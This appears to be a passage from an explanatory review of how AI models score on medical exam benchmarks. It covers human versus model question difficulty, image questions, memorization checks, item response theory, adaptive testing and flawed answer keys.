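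For each question, Nananukul and Kejriwal counted how many of the twelve main models chose the key. This count is like facility, with AI models as the test-takers.

| Benchmark | Questions | All twelve right | All twelve wrong | Models split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 668 (52%) | 12 (1%) | 593 (47%) |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 395 (40%) | 48 (5%) | 557 (56%) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 286 (57%) | 42 (8%) | 172 (34%) |
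| MedBullets | 303 | 99 (33%) | 5 (2%) | 199 (66%) |

A question helps to rank these models only if some get it right and others get it wrong. On MedQA, 680 questions did not separate the twelve models, even though the weakest scored only 67.5% overall. The four best models disagreed on only 445 of the 3,076 questions across all the benchmarks. The 12 MedQA questions that every model missed may not all be hard, since an AI audit by the same researchers found problems with the answer keys of most such questions.

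### Why do models score lower on MedBullets?

Every model did worse on MedBullets than on MedQA, by between 5.5 and 16.2 points. The six larger models lost 7.7 points on average, and the six smaller ones lost 12.3. Both sets contain USMLE-style questions, so the size of the drop needs explaining.

MedBullets may be harder, since Chen and colleagues built it to be challenging. Alternatively, the models may have had more exposure to MedQA. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) suggests that MedBullets questions are less likely to have appeared in models' training data, because they were posted online only from April 2022. This argument is weaker for the models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, because the questions were all online by the end of 2023 and the oldest of those models came out in July 2024. But MedQA has been available for longer, and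 developers could have trained their models on its more than 10,000 training questions, which come from the same sources as its test questions.

The reconstruction test gives some evidence against the exposure explanation. If the models had memorized more of MedQA, they should reconstruct more of its hidden questions from the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal found almost no difference between the sets, with the twelve models reconstructing an average of 20% of the questions in each.

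However, this test is a weak detector of memory. Two AI raters inspected 120 successful reconstructions and judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither rater found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In a separate test, models were given the first half of a question to complete. They almost never reproduced the original wording, and telling them which benchmark the question came from did not help. Nananukul and Kejriwal found no sign that models had memorized questions from either set word for word, but a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

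Difficulty probably explains most of the drop. Giving both sets of questions to the same few hundred medical students would help test this. If the students also scored about 8 points lower on MedBullets, difficulty alone would be enough to explain the larger models' drop.

### Which differences between models are real?

Even if two benchmarks were equally hard, a model would not get exactly the same score on both. It would be lucky with some questions and unlucky with others. The standard error is the usual measure of this chance variation. For a model that answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is:

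standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 95% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273) = 0.0061, or about 0.6 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors on either side gives a range of 93.8% to 96.2%. Ranges calculated this way will contain the model's long-run score about 95% of the time. The calculation treats the 1,273 questions as a random sample of similar ones. It doesn't allow for errors in the answer key or for models that change their answers from one attempt to the next.

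A difference between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores vary. If the two vary independently, the standard error of the difference near 95% is about 0.9 points, so a gap of less than about 1.7 points could easily be chance. Nananukul and Kejriwal report these scores for the top four models on MedQA:

| Model | MedQA score | Gap to first place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.66% | – |
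| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.66% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.42% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.95% | 0.71 |

Chance could easily explain all these gaps, the largest of which is nine questions. Comparing two models' answers question by question can be more precise, since they took the same questions, but a nine-question lead would still be convincing only if the models had disagreed on no more than about 20 questions. The next model, Google's MedGemma 27B, scored 91.99%, which is 2.7 points behind the leaders and more than chance would readily explain. Two Qwen models trail it by one question.

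Harder benchmarks are often smaller, so they don't necessarily solve the problem. A score of 88% on the 303 MedBullets questions has a standard error of 1.9 points, three times the figure for MedQA. The same four models led on both benchmarks, but in a different order, and only five questions separated first from fourth on MedBullets.

Licensing boards tell candidates about this kind of uncertainty. USMLE's specimen *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) shows a candidate who passed with 219 points when the minimum was 218. It gives a standard error of 8 points and a range of 211 to 227, so the candidate could quite possibly fail on another set of questions. For comparisons between candidates, USMLE (2024) puts the standard error of the difference at about 8 points on Step 2 CK. It considers two people likely to differ in proficiency if their scores are at least twice that far apart. This threshold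 of about 16 points is slightly more than the standard deviation of scores among first-time candidates from American and Canadian schools.

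## Are the questions that are hard for people also hard for AI?

How hard a question is for people only partly predicts how hard it is for AI. AI models make more mistakes on questions that many people get wrong, but the strongest models still answer nearly all of those questions correctly. Many of the questions they miss are only moderately hard for people. A model's score therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as a candidate's, and choosing questions that people get wrong is not a reliable way to make a test harder for AI.

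### Students and models on the German exams

The most detailed evidence comes from the official German exams. In early 2026, Cirkel and colleagues tested thirteen models on 7,485 questions from 24 exams held between 2019 and 2024. The exam institute's student results covered 119,878 sittings. Five models couldn't accept images, so the main comparison used only text questions, 3,227 from the M1 and 3,244 from the M2. Students averaged 71% on the M1 questions and 75% on the M2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.6% and 98.9%.

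Cirkel and colleagues measured how hard each question was for students and for models by the share of each group that missed it. The correlation between the two measures was 0.32 on the M1 and 0.33 on the M2.

The study classed a question as hard for students if no more than 30% of them got it right, and as hard for models if at least two of ten leading models missed it.

| Exam | Text questions | Hard for students | Hard for models | Hard for both |
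|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3,227 | 128 | 93 | 12 |
| M2 | 3,244 | 197 | 323 | 40 |

If difficulty for students and difficulty for models were unrelated, about 4 M1 questions and 20 M2 questions would fall in the last column by chance. The actual overlap is two to three times as large, so the two are related. But about 90% of the M1 questions and 80% of the M2 questions that were hard for students were not hard for models.

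The average scores on these groups of questions were:

| | M1, hard for students | M1, hard for models | M2, hard for students | M2, hard for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22.1% | 55.8% | 19.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.4% | 89.2% | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 79.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.9% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 83.0% |

On the questions that were hard for students, they scored about as well as they would have by guessing among the five options. The three models scored at most 2.4 points lower on those questions than on all the text questions.

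The scores on questions that were hard for models need more caution. Cirkel and colleagues warn that these scores are partly circular, because the same models' mistakes determined which questions went into the group. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 12 text questions on the whole M1, and 10 of them are among the 93 in this group. Its 89% here is lower than its 99.6% largely because the group leaves out most of the questions it got right. Each model answered each question only once, so some mistakes may have been slips it would not repeat.

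Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), scored 60% on the M2 questions that were hard for models, slightly below the student average. Because of the circularity, this is weak evidence that students are better at such questions. One of the published scores for GLM-5, another open-weight model, must be wrong. Its 52% on these questions would mean 155 mistakes, but its 96.4% on all the M2 text questions would mean only 116 in total.

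The high scores on questions that were hard for students don't have this problem, because nobody used the models' answers to choose those questions.

### Average scores still fall as questions get harder

The connection between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is easier to see in averages. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four models 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 national exams. Using a preparation school's statistics, they called a question easy if at least 90% of students got it right, moderate if 70–89% did, and difficult if fewer than 70% did.

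| Model | Easy (437) | Moderate (223) | Difficult (133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Grok-4 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 87.2% |

The four models made mistakes three to seven times as often on difficult questions as on easy ones. This is compatible with a low correlation, because even the model that did worst on the difficult questions got 87% of them right. A model is more likely to miss a question that students find difficult, but it will probably still answer correctly.

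Models built for speed can lose more accuracy as questions get harder. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT* studied 316 questions from the fall 2024 M2, using five difficulty levels that came from users of the study site AMBOSS. GPT-5 Instant scored 98.9% on the easiest level and 78.1% on the hardest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 98.9% to 81.3%.

The link is weakest in American data. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, some quite old, on the 667 retired USMLE questions that NBME released. The correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.13. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people, barely less than the 76% for all questions. One reason may be that USMLE trials remove most questions that nearly everyone or hardly anyone gets right, which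 leaves less variation in difficulty. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, which used orthopedic exam questions, found no meaningful correlation.

### Is the weak correlation just a ceiling effect?

These correlations with human difficulty will be low if models answer nearly every question correctly, even if people and models find the same questions hard. When every model answers two questions correctly, the results don't show which one is harder for models.

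*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It used twelve configurations of four models: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. The main comparison covered the 828 questions with complete data. Questions that more people answered correctly also tended to be answered correctly by more configurations, with a correlation of 0.40. On 80.7% of the questions, all twelve configurations were right.

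With so many ties, the correlation could have reached only about √(1 − 0.807³), or 0.69, even if the questions that models missed had been exactly the ones people found hardest, in the same order of difficulty.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people and models found the same questions hard but models were better overall. They gave the models the same advantage on every question by multiplying the candidates' odds of a correct answer by a fixed number. Suppose the number is 20. A question that 50% of candidates get right has odds of 1 to 1, which become 20 to 1, so models would get it right 95% of the time. A question that 20% get right has odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 1, or 83%. The researchers chose the number that reproduced the models' real average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times.

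The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63, and every run gave one above 0.40. It also produced about 51 questions that most candidates missed and every configuration got right, compared with 147 in the real exams. The conclusion held when the researchers varied the size of the advantage and allowed for guessing.

So the ceiling probably explains only part of the low correlation. The simulation rules out only an advantage that is the same for every question, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations based on a single scale of difficulty remain possible. The twelve configurations also come from only four models, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A simulation that treated them as twelve independent test-takers would predict too high a correlation and too few questions that all twelve get right.

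Another way around the ceiling effect is to use the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which varies even among questions the model gets right. Xiong and colleagues recorded this probability for thirteen open-weight models. For the best-performing models, the correlation with human difficulty rose from 0.27 using right-or-wrong scoring to 0.33 on USMLE questions and 0.39 on PANCE questions using probabilities. The agreement is still modest.

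### What kinds of questions do models miss?

Cirkel and colleagues gave five of their models the ten clearest examples of questions that were hard only for models and the ten clearest that were hard only for students. They asked the models to describe each set, without explaining how they had chosen the questions.

On the M1, the questions that were hard for models tended to ask which concept or term fitted a described situation, often a psychological or social one, while those hard for students tended to be about mechanisms in the natural sciences. On the M2, models had more trouble choosing the right next step in a realistic situation, sometimes with a legal, administrative or ethical side. Students had more trouble recognizing a specific clinical or laboratory pattern and recalling a particular test or standard treatment.

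It seems plausible that obscure facts are a bigger problem for students than for software trained on vast amounts of text, but the evidence is thin. Models that had taken the test described the questions, no person classified them, and outsiders can't check the texts because they are confidential. The models also weren't told that the questions came from a German exam, so they may have applied the wrong country's rules.

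A physician and a medical student in Japan reviewed the wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' study and found 15 similar mistakes, in which a model had trouble deciding which action should come first. More often, a model misread an image (32 cases) or chose several options when the question allowed only one (31 cases). Those 31 answers all included the correct option, so the difficulty may have had more to do with following instructions than with medicine.

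When models are wrong, they often choose the same distractor as people. The models in the Spanish study missed different questions from candidates, but 64% of their 672 wrong answers were the most popular wrong option among candidates. Random choice among the three distractors would give 33%, and choosing wrong options in the same proportions as candidates would give 65%.

### Questions with images

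Models have more trouble with images than people do. The German M1 exams included 520 questions with images such as X-rays, photographs and diagrams, and the M2 exams included 432.

| | M1 text | M1 image | M2 text | M2 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 71.2% | 64.3% | 74.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 92.1% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 82.5% | 98.2% | 90.7% |
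| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 46.2% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

All eight models that could process images lost more points than students did between text questions and image questions, except Gemini on the M1. Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model, fell from 23 points above the student average on M1 text questions to 18 points below it on M1 image questions.

Cirkel and colleagues also found that students' error rate was 1.24 times as high on M1 image questions as on text questions, while Gemini's was 7.2 times as high and Claude's 23.5 times. These ratios exaggerate the problem for the strongest models, which make so few errors on text that a small increase produces a large ratio. Cirkel and colleagues advise against using the ratios to rank models.

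Most models lost fewer points on the M2. Cirkel and colleagues suggest that its case descriptions may give enough information to answer some questions without the image. The Spanish study supports this idea. The researchers withheld the images on the nursing and pharmacy exams, and 71% of the models' answers to 24 image questions were still correct, far more than the 25% expected from guessing. On the medical exam, the models received the images and scored 90% on image questions and 97% on the rest. A correct answer to an image question is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret the image.

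The four models in the Japanese study scored 91% to 96% on 203 image questions, compared with 97% to 98% on the other questions. The reviewers noticed that models confused left and right on X-rays and CT scans.

### Could the models have memorized the answers?

Memorization could also weaken the correlation, because a model that has memorized the answers is as likely to get hard questions right as easy ones. The German questions are not freely available online, but commercial study services reproduce them for subscribers under license.

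Cirkel and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in two ways. Three open-weight models had training data that ended between the spring and fall exams of 2024, so memorization should have given them an advantage on the spring exams. They scored up to 0.9 points lower on the fall M1 and up to 3.4 points lower on the fall M2, but chance could explain the differences. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data extended into 2025, also scored 2.3 to 3.8 points lower on the fall M2, which suggests that the fall exam was harder. Models also did not consistently do better on older exams, whose questions had had more time to spread online.

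These checks make large-scale copying unlikely, but the margins of error were several points wide, and models may have seen paraphrased versions.

The Japanese government released the 2025 exam questions after the training data of all four models ended. On the 62 difficult questions from that exam, the models scored between 90% and 95%, and each did better than on the difficult questions from 2019. Models evidently don't need to have seen the official release to do well on questions that many students miss.

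### What a human pass mark means for a model

Exam boards set a pass mark by judging how a barely competent person would do on each question. A person who scores 60% has usually answered most of the easy questions correctly and missed many of the hard ones. A model with the same score may have a different pattern of right and wrong answers, so the examiners' description of a borderline candidate may not fit it.

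Of the 323 M2 questions that were hard for models, 283 were not hard for students. This doesn't affect whether current models pass, because they score far above the pass mark, but it does affect what examiners can infer from a pass. They might reasonably expect a human candidate who recognizes a rare laboratory pattern to know what to do next in a more ordinary case, but that expectation is less reliable for models.

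However, there is little sign that strong models fail on the basics. Students averaged 63% on those 323 questions, compared with 75% overall, so the questions were not especially easy. The Spanish study found no questions that were easy for people but that most models missed, and Li and colleagues found none among their USMLE questions, although a ceiling effect would produce the same result. None of the models in the Japanese study chose a "forbidden" option, which can make a candidate fail automatically.

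A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. García-Hidalgo and colleagues could not test for this formally because they had only all candidates' combined results, not each person's answers.

### Can developers make a benchmark harder by choosing questions that people fail?

Choosing questions that students found hard is not a very effective way to build a test that separates the leading AI models. On the German questions that were hard for students, the best and worst of the three commercial models differed by only three questions on the M1 and four on the M2. Chance could easily produce gaps that small. Choosing these questions raised the share that were hard for models from 3% to 9% on the M1 and from 10% to 20% on the M2, but at least four-fifths of the chosen questions would still have done little to distinguish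 between the models.

Choosing questions that models miss spreads the scores out more but has the circularity problem. Developers can reduce this problem by using one group of models to choose the questions and testing a different group on them. They also need experts to check the answer keys, because a question with a wrong key can look hard for every good model. Wrong keys were less of a risk in the German exams because the institute had already reviewed questions that students challenged and removed the invalid ones.

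Image questions are another option, since the models' scores differed much more on them than on text questions, especially on the M1. Developers would first need to remove any that models can answer without seeing the image.

Any set of questions chosen because they are hard for models will also go out of date quickly. On a fixed set of recent German text questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66% and GPT-5.4 scored 98%.

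## Can scores be corrected for the difficulty of the questions?

Item response theory can correct scores for difficulty, because it estimates test-takers' ability and the properties of the questions together. The correction matters most when AI models have answered different questions. When they have all answered the same ones, as on most benchmarks, difficulty alone can't change their ranking, though differences in how well the questions separate stronger from weaker models can. In a study of 71 models, the corrected ranking agreed only slightly better with outside benchmarks than a ranking by plain accuracy. The method has been more useful for shortening tests.

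### The two-parameter model

The most common version describes each item with two numbers. Difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination, *a*, is how steeply that chance rises with ability, so it captures the same property as the simple top-half-minus-bottom-half measure that exam boards use. The test-taker has a single number, ability, written θ (theta). The chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of *a*(θ − *b*):

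P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Researchers usually set the scale so that the average test-taker has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For example, a fairly strong test-taker with θ = 1 has about a 95% chance of correctly answering an easy item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, because *a*(θ − *b*) is 3. On a hard item with the same *a* but *b* = 2, *a*(θ − *b*) is −1.5 and the chance is about 18%.

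An item's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. On an item of difficulty 0, a rise in ability from −1 to 1 increases that chance from 38% to 62% if *a* is 0.5, and from 12% to 88% if *a* is 2.

The formula does not account for guessing. It gives a very weak test-taker almost no chance of answering a hard item correctly, although random guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of a correct answer for each item, but it needs more data.

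### Why difficulty alone doesn't change the order

If every AI model has taken the same items, the two-parameter item response model gives no extra credit for answering the harder ones correctly.

To estimate a model's ability, a statistician looks for the value of θ that makes its actual pattern of answers most probable. Suppose the values of *a* and *b* are already known, and let *x* be 1 for an item the model got right and 0 for one it got wrong. If the answers are independent of one another at a given ability, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of P for every right answer and 1 − P for every wrong one. The logarithm of this product, the log-likelihood, is:

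log L(θ) = θ × Σ*ax* − Σ*abx* + Σ ln(1 − P)

The middle term contains the difficulty of the items the model got right, but it doesn't contain θ. It moves the whole curve up or down without moving the peak. The last term depends on θ but not on which answers were right. The model's answers can therefore affect the estimate only through Σ*ax*, the sum of the discriminations of the items it got right. At the peak,

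Σ*ax* = Σ*a*P

The right-hand side grows as θ grows, so a model with a larger weighted score always gets a higher ability estimate.

A test might have four items with discriminations of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2. If Model A gets only the first two right and Model B only the last two, both score 50%, but A's weighted score is 1 and B's is 4. If all four items have a difficulty of 0, the estimated abilities are −0.86 for A and 0.86 for B.

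If A's two items were very hard (*b* = 2) and B's were easy (*b* = −1), the estimates would be −1.65 for A and 0.26 for B. A would still be behind even though it solved the hard questions, because it missed two easy items that strong test-takers almost never miss. Its two correct answers add little to its estimate because weak test-takers get those items right nearly as often as strong ones do.

If all the items discriminate equally, the weighted score is the number of correct answers multiplied by a constant, so it ranks models the same way accuracy does. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove the converse, that the number of correct answers captures all the information a test provides about ability only if the items discriminate equally. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy is implicitly assuming equal discrimination. *Position*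 (2025), a paper on what "capability" means in AI testing, warns that switching to item response theory changes the definition of ability as well as the arithmetic, and that readers may not notice.

### When models answer different questions

Difficulty matters when models have answered different questions. Suppose two models each answer 7 out of 10 questions correctly, and every question has a discrimination of 1. If one model's questions all have a difficulty of −1 and the other's all have a difficulty of 1, the estimated abilities are about −0.15 and 1.85. Exam boards correct for the same problem when they equate two forms of an exam.

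Leaderboards that average whatever results are available for each model can have this problem. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that such averages rank models in the wrong order and that item response theory recovers the right one. Part of its evidence is data simulated from the two-parameter item response model itself, which is close to the best case for the method. With real data, the correction also requires item values on a common scale, so some models must have answered questions from both sets.

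### MEDIRT

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the two-parameter model to medical questions in a system they call MEDIRT. They pooled 7,906 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA and had a language model sort them into 11 topics from the USMLE Step 1 outline. They then drew 100 questions at random from each topic and gave all 1,100 to 71 models of widely varying strength.

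An ability score for cardiology makes sense only if the cardiology questions measure one ability. Luo and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, which looks for a common factor behind right and wrong answers. They kept a question only if that factor explained at least 9% of the variation in its results. This removed 41% of the test and left 645 questions. Most topics had 55 to 69 questions left, but communication skills had only 31. Luo and colleagues then fitted a separate two-parameter model to each topic and averaged the 11 ability scores.

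The new scores changed the order of some models. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 58.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano 61.2%, but Claude had the higher ability score, 1.51 against 1.38. The difficulty values added little information, since within each topic their correlation with the share of models that missed the question was at least 0.96.

To test the method, Luo and colleagues estimated the item values from 57 of the models. They then estimated each remaining model's ability from 80% of the questions and predicted whether it would answer the rest correctly. These predictions were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.2% when they used all 1,100 questions. The paper gives no figure for a simpler rule, such as predicting that a model will get a question right if most other models did, so it is hard to judge how good this result is. The improvement may also just mean that the questions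 left after the check were easier to predict.

They also compared MEDIRT's ranking with rankings from outside benchmarks, using Kendall's tau. This is roughly the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The main comparison used six benchmarks:

| Outside benchmark | Models in common | Accuracy | MEDIRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, users' votes on medical answers | 36 | 0.568 | 0.594 |
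| LMArena, experts' votes only | 21 | 0.438 | 0.476 |
| MedHELM | 6 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 8 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| Medical safety (MedSafety) | 14 | 0.508 | 0.552 |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.455 | 0.485 |

MEDIRT's ranking was closer than the accuracy ranking in four cases and tied with it in two, but the differences are tiny. On the open-ended questions, 12 models make 66 pairs, and MEDIRT put one more pair in the right order than accuracy did. On the safety benchmark, it put two more pairs out of 91 in the right order.

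None of the differences was statistically significant. Luo and colleagues reply that too few models appear on both lists for any single comparison to reach significance, and that readers should look at the consistent direction instead. But if each of the four differences were a coin toss, all four would favor the same method one time in eight. The four also aren't independent, because the experts' votes are a subset of LMArena's data. Luo and colleagues left four other benchmarks out of this count because neither ranking clearly agreed with them. On one of those, which tested writing clinical notes, the ranking by accuracy agreed slightly better than MEDIRT's.

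MEDIRT may well be a slight improvement on accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The results also give no strong reason to distrust a ranking by accuracy when all the models have taken the same test.

The topic scores could be more useful to a hospital that wants a model for one kind of work. GPT-5 came first overall and led in 8 of the 11 topics, but Kimi K2, which ranked about eleventh, beat it in communication skills by 2.04 to 1.05. However, that topic has only 31 questions, and Luo and colleagues advise caution about its scores.

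### Models that fail easier questions

Luo and colleagues also sorted the questions into five tiers, from extremely easy to extremely hard, and compared each model's accuracy across them. As expected, the accuracy of Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models, fell from 73.1% on the easiest tier to 2.6% on the hardest. Other models did better on a harder tier than on an easier one. Codex Mini, third overall, got 88.5% of the extremely easy questions right and 98.1% of the easy ones. A version of CodeLlama scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones.

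Luo and colleagues call this "difficulty-insensitive responding". They suggest that such models react to the surface form of a question rather than its content, but acknowledge that their analysis can't establish the cause. They recommend extra testing before anyone uses such a model in high-stakes work.

At least 30 of the 71 models are on the list, but some of their reversals are very small. Several are half a percentage point or less, which is about one question, and some are listed as 0.0 points. Of the 17 listed models in the top 26, 16 have the same reversal, from extremely easy to easy. Since these models come from different companies, the most likely explanation is a handful of odd questions in the easiest tier. CodeLlama's result may be due to the format of its replies. It got only 14.8% of all questions right, and the scoring program marked a reply as wrong if it could not find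 a clear answer letter.

When a gap is as large as Codex Mini's, it is still worth checking which questions the model missed, because a model that gets basic questions wrong could be dangerous in ways that its average score would not show.

### Adaptive testing

Once researchers know the item values for a large question bank, they can test a model without giving it every question. A computerized adaptive test chooses each question based on the test-taker's previous answers. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried this on 38 models with 2,815 confidential questions from a Chinese national test for medical students. The item values came from the answers of more than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year students.

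The test starts with a random question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that would add the most information at that ability:

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

P × (1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of being right. A question the model is almost certain to get right, or wrong, adds very little. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which describes a similar method for general AI benchmarks, notes that high discrimination helps most when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability.

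The test stops when the standard error of the estimate falls to about 0.316, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is approximately 1 / √(1 + total information), where the 1 under the root comes from initially assuming that abilities are spread like the students'. Total information must therefore reach about 9. With an average discrimination of 1 and perfectly matched questions, each question adds 0.25, so the test takes 9 / 0.25 = 36 questions.

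The actual average was 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank. Testing time fell from almost seven hours per model to about eight minutes, and the amount of text processed fell by 98%. The short tests' ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, and typically differed from them by 0.15 of the students' standard deviation. They also correlated at about 0.83 with scores on 141 open-ended medical questions graded by AI.

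Most of this reduction in questions comes from accepting a less precise score, which doesn't require an adaptive method. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, a test needed 89 questions to reach the same standard error if they were chosen randomly, and 58 if they were chosen adaptively. Random selection alone would thus cut the question bank by 97%, and adaptive selection would cut the remainder by about a third. With the real models, random tests of the same length as the adaptive ones underestimated the strongest models and ranked the top model, OpenAI's o1, third.

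Zheng and colleagues report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, a surprisingly good result for such a short test. Five of the models had full-bank abilities between 0.97 and 0.99, far too close for a test with a standard error of about 0.3 to separate. Chance would put those five in the right order only about one time in a hundred. They attribute the match to clear gaps between groups of models, but that can't account for the correct order within a group. Other researchers should not expect a perfect match.

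The test was also less efficient for the best models. Their abilities were above 2, but the average question difficulty was close to 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.20, and the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44. A model with an ability of 2.25 has an 85% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.5, which gives only half as much information as a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability. o1 needed 73 questions, while models near the student average needed 23. The adaptive test also gave each of the eight strongest models a higher ability than the full bank did, by 0.08 to 0.26. Newer models' abilities are probably even further above the difficulty of the hardest questions.

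An adaptive test mostly gives a strong model hard questions, so it is also unlikely to reveal gaps in the model's basic knowledge. To address this, Zheng and colleagues propose a compulsory set of questions on safety and fundamentals that every model would have to pass. They present their test as a cheap way to screen models and monitor new versions, and say it can't replace clinical trials.

Few AI benchmarks could adopt the method immediately. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that adaptive tests typically need a bank of items with known values, which a new benchmark may not have. Somebody first has to give all the questions to many test-takers to find those values.

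### Whose answers should set the item values?

The test-takers used to estimate difficulty can be people or AI models, and both choices have drawbacks. Estimates based on tens of thousands of students are precise, but a question's difficulty for people only partly predicts its difficulty for models. A question that Zheng and colleagues' program chose to match a model's ability may have been trivial for that model.

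Values based on models avoid this problem but depend on which models took part, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes. If half of the models in a study are small and can't follow the answer format, a question may get a high discrimination value because it separates them from the rest, even if it doesn't help compare the best models. The ability scale also depends on the group tested. In MEDIRT, an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models tested, while the scale in Zheng and colleagues' study is based on Chinese medical students.

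There are also far fewer models than students. NBME tries out each new question on at least 200 candidates, whereas MEDIRT estimated two values per question from 71 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks. They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can produce unreliable question values and rankings when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover the question values well. They recommend that researchers simulate data from their own fitted statistical model and check whether the analysis recovers the values they put in.

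Many models also have similar designs and training data, so 71 models provide less information than 71 unrelated test-takers would. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) explains that testing the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add a new test-taker.

Takayama and Shimizu propose using the probability each model gives to the correct option as well as whether its answer was right. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the item values more than adding the same number of models with only right-or-wrong results. But these probabilities are not available for some models, and models that reason before answering may not have a comparable figure. Takayama and Shimizu also found systematic shifts in ability when they combined two public collections of results on MMLU,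 a general knowledge test. The two collections had used different testing procedures.

### What the correction can't fix

Item values go out of date as models improve. A question that discriminated well among older models does not separate newer ones that all answer it correctly, as recent models do on about half of MedQA.

The correction also can't undo a ceiling effect. If a model answers everything correctly, Σ*ax* equals the sum of all the discriminations. Σ*a*P can reach that sum only if P is exactly 1 for every item, which would require infinite ability. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by assuming how abilities are distributed, but two models with perfect scores on the same test will still get the same estimate, and only harder questions can separate them.

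Item response theory can help find questions with wrong answer keys, since strong models tend to be marked wrong on them more often than weak ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this pattern on non-medical benchmarks, and an AI check classified 95% of the 200 most suspect questions as having wrong keys. Someone who knows the subject still has to supply the right answers.

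If the cases in a benchmark are unrealistically tidy, the results may show no suspicious pattern. The questions will still separate strong models from weak ones, and the scores will precisely measure how well each model handles tidy cases.

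## Does every exam question have one best answer?

Most licensing-style questions have one best answer, but some have two or none, and a few have the wrong answer marked as correct. When physicians rechecked MedQA's test questions, they judged about 7% to be flawed on a strict count and up to 21% on a loose one. Even a doctor who knew everything about medicine would therefore lose points on MedQA. The best models already score about as high as that doctor probably would, so further gains may not reflect greater medical knowledge.

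### What "best" means

The official answer to an exam question may not be what a good doctor would do, because it only has to be better than the other listed options in the judgment of the people who wrote and reviewed the question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) adapted 55 questions from a surgery textbook, giving each one two options, for *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of datasets for studying how well people and AI spot faulty reasoning. The surgical resident who reviewed the questions always preferred the official answer, but noted that for two of them the best choice was not listed.

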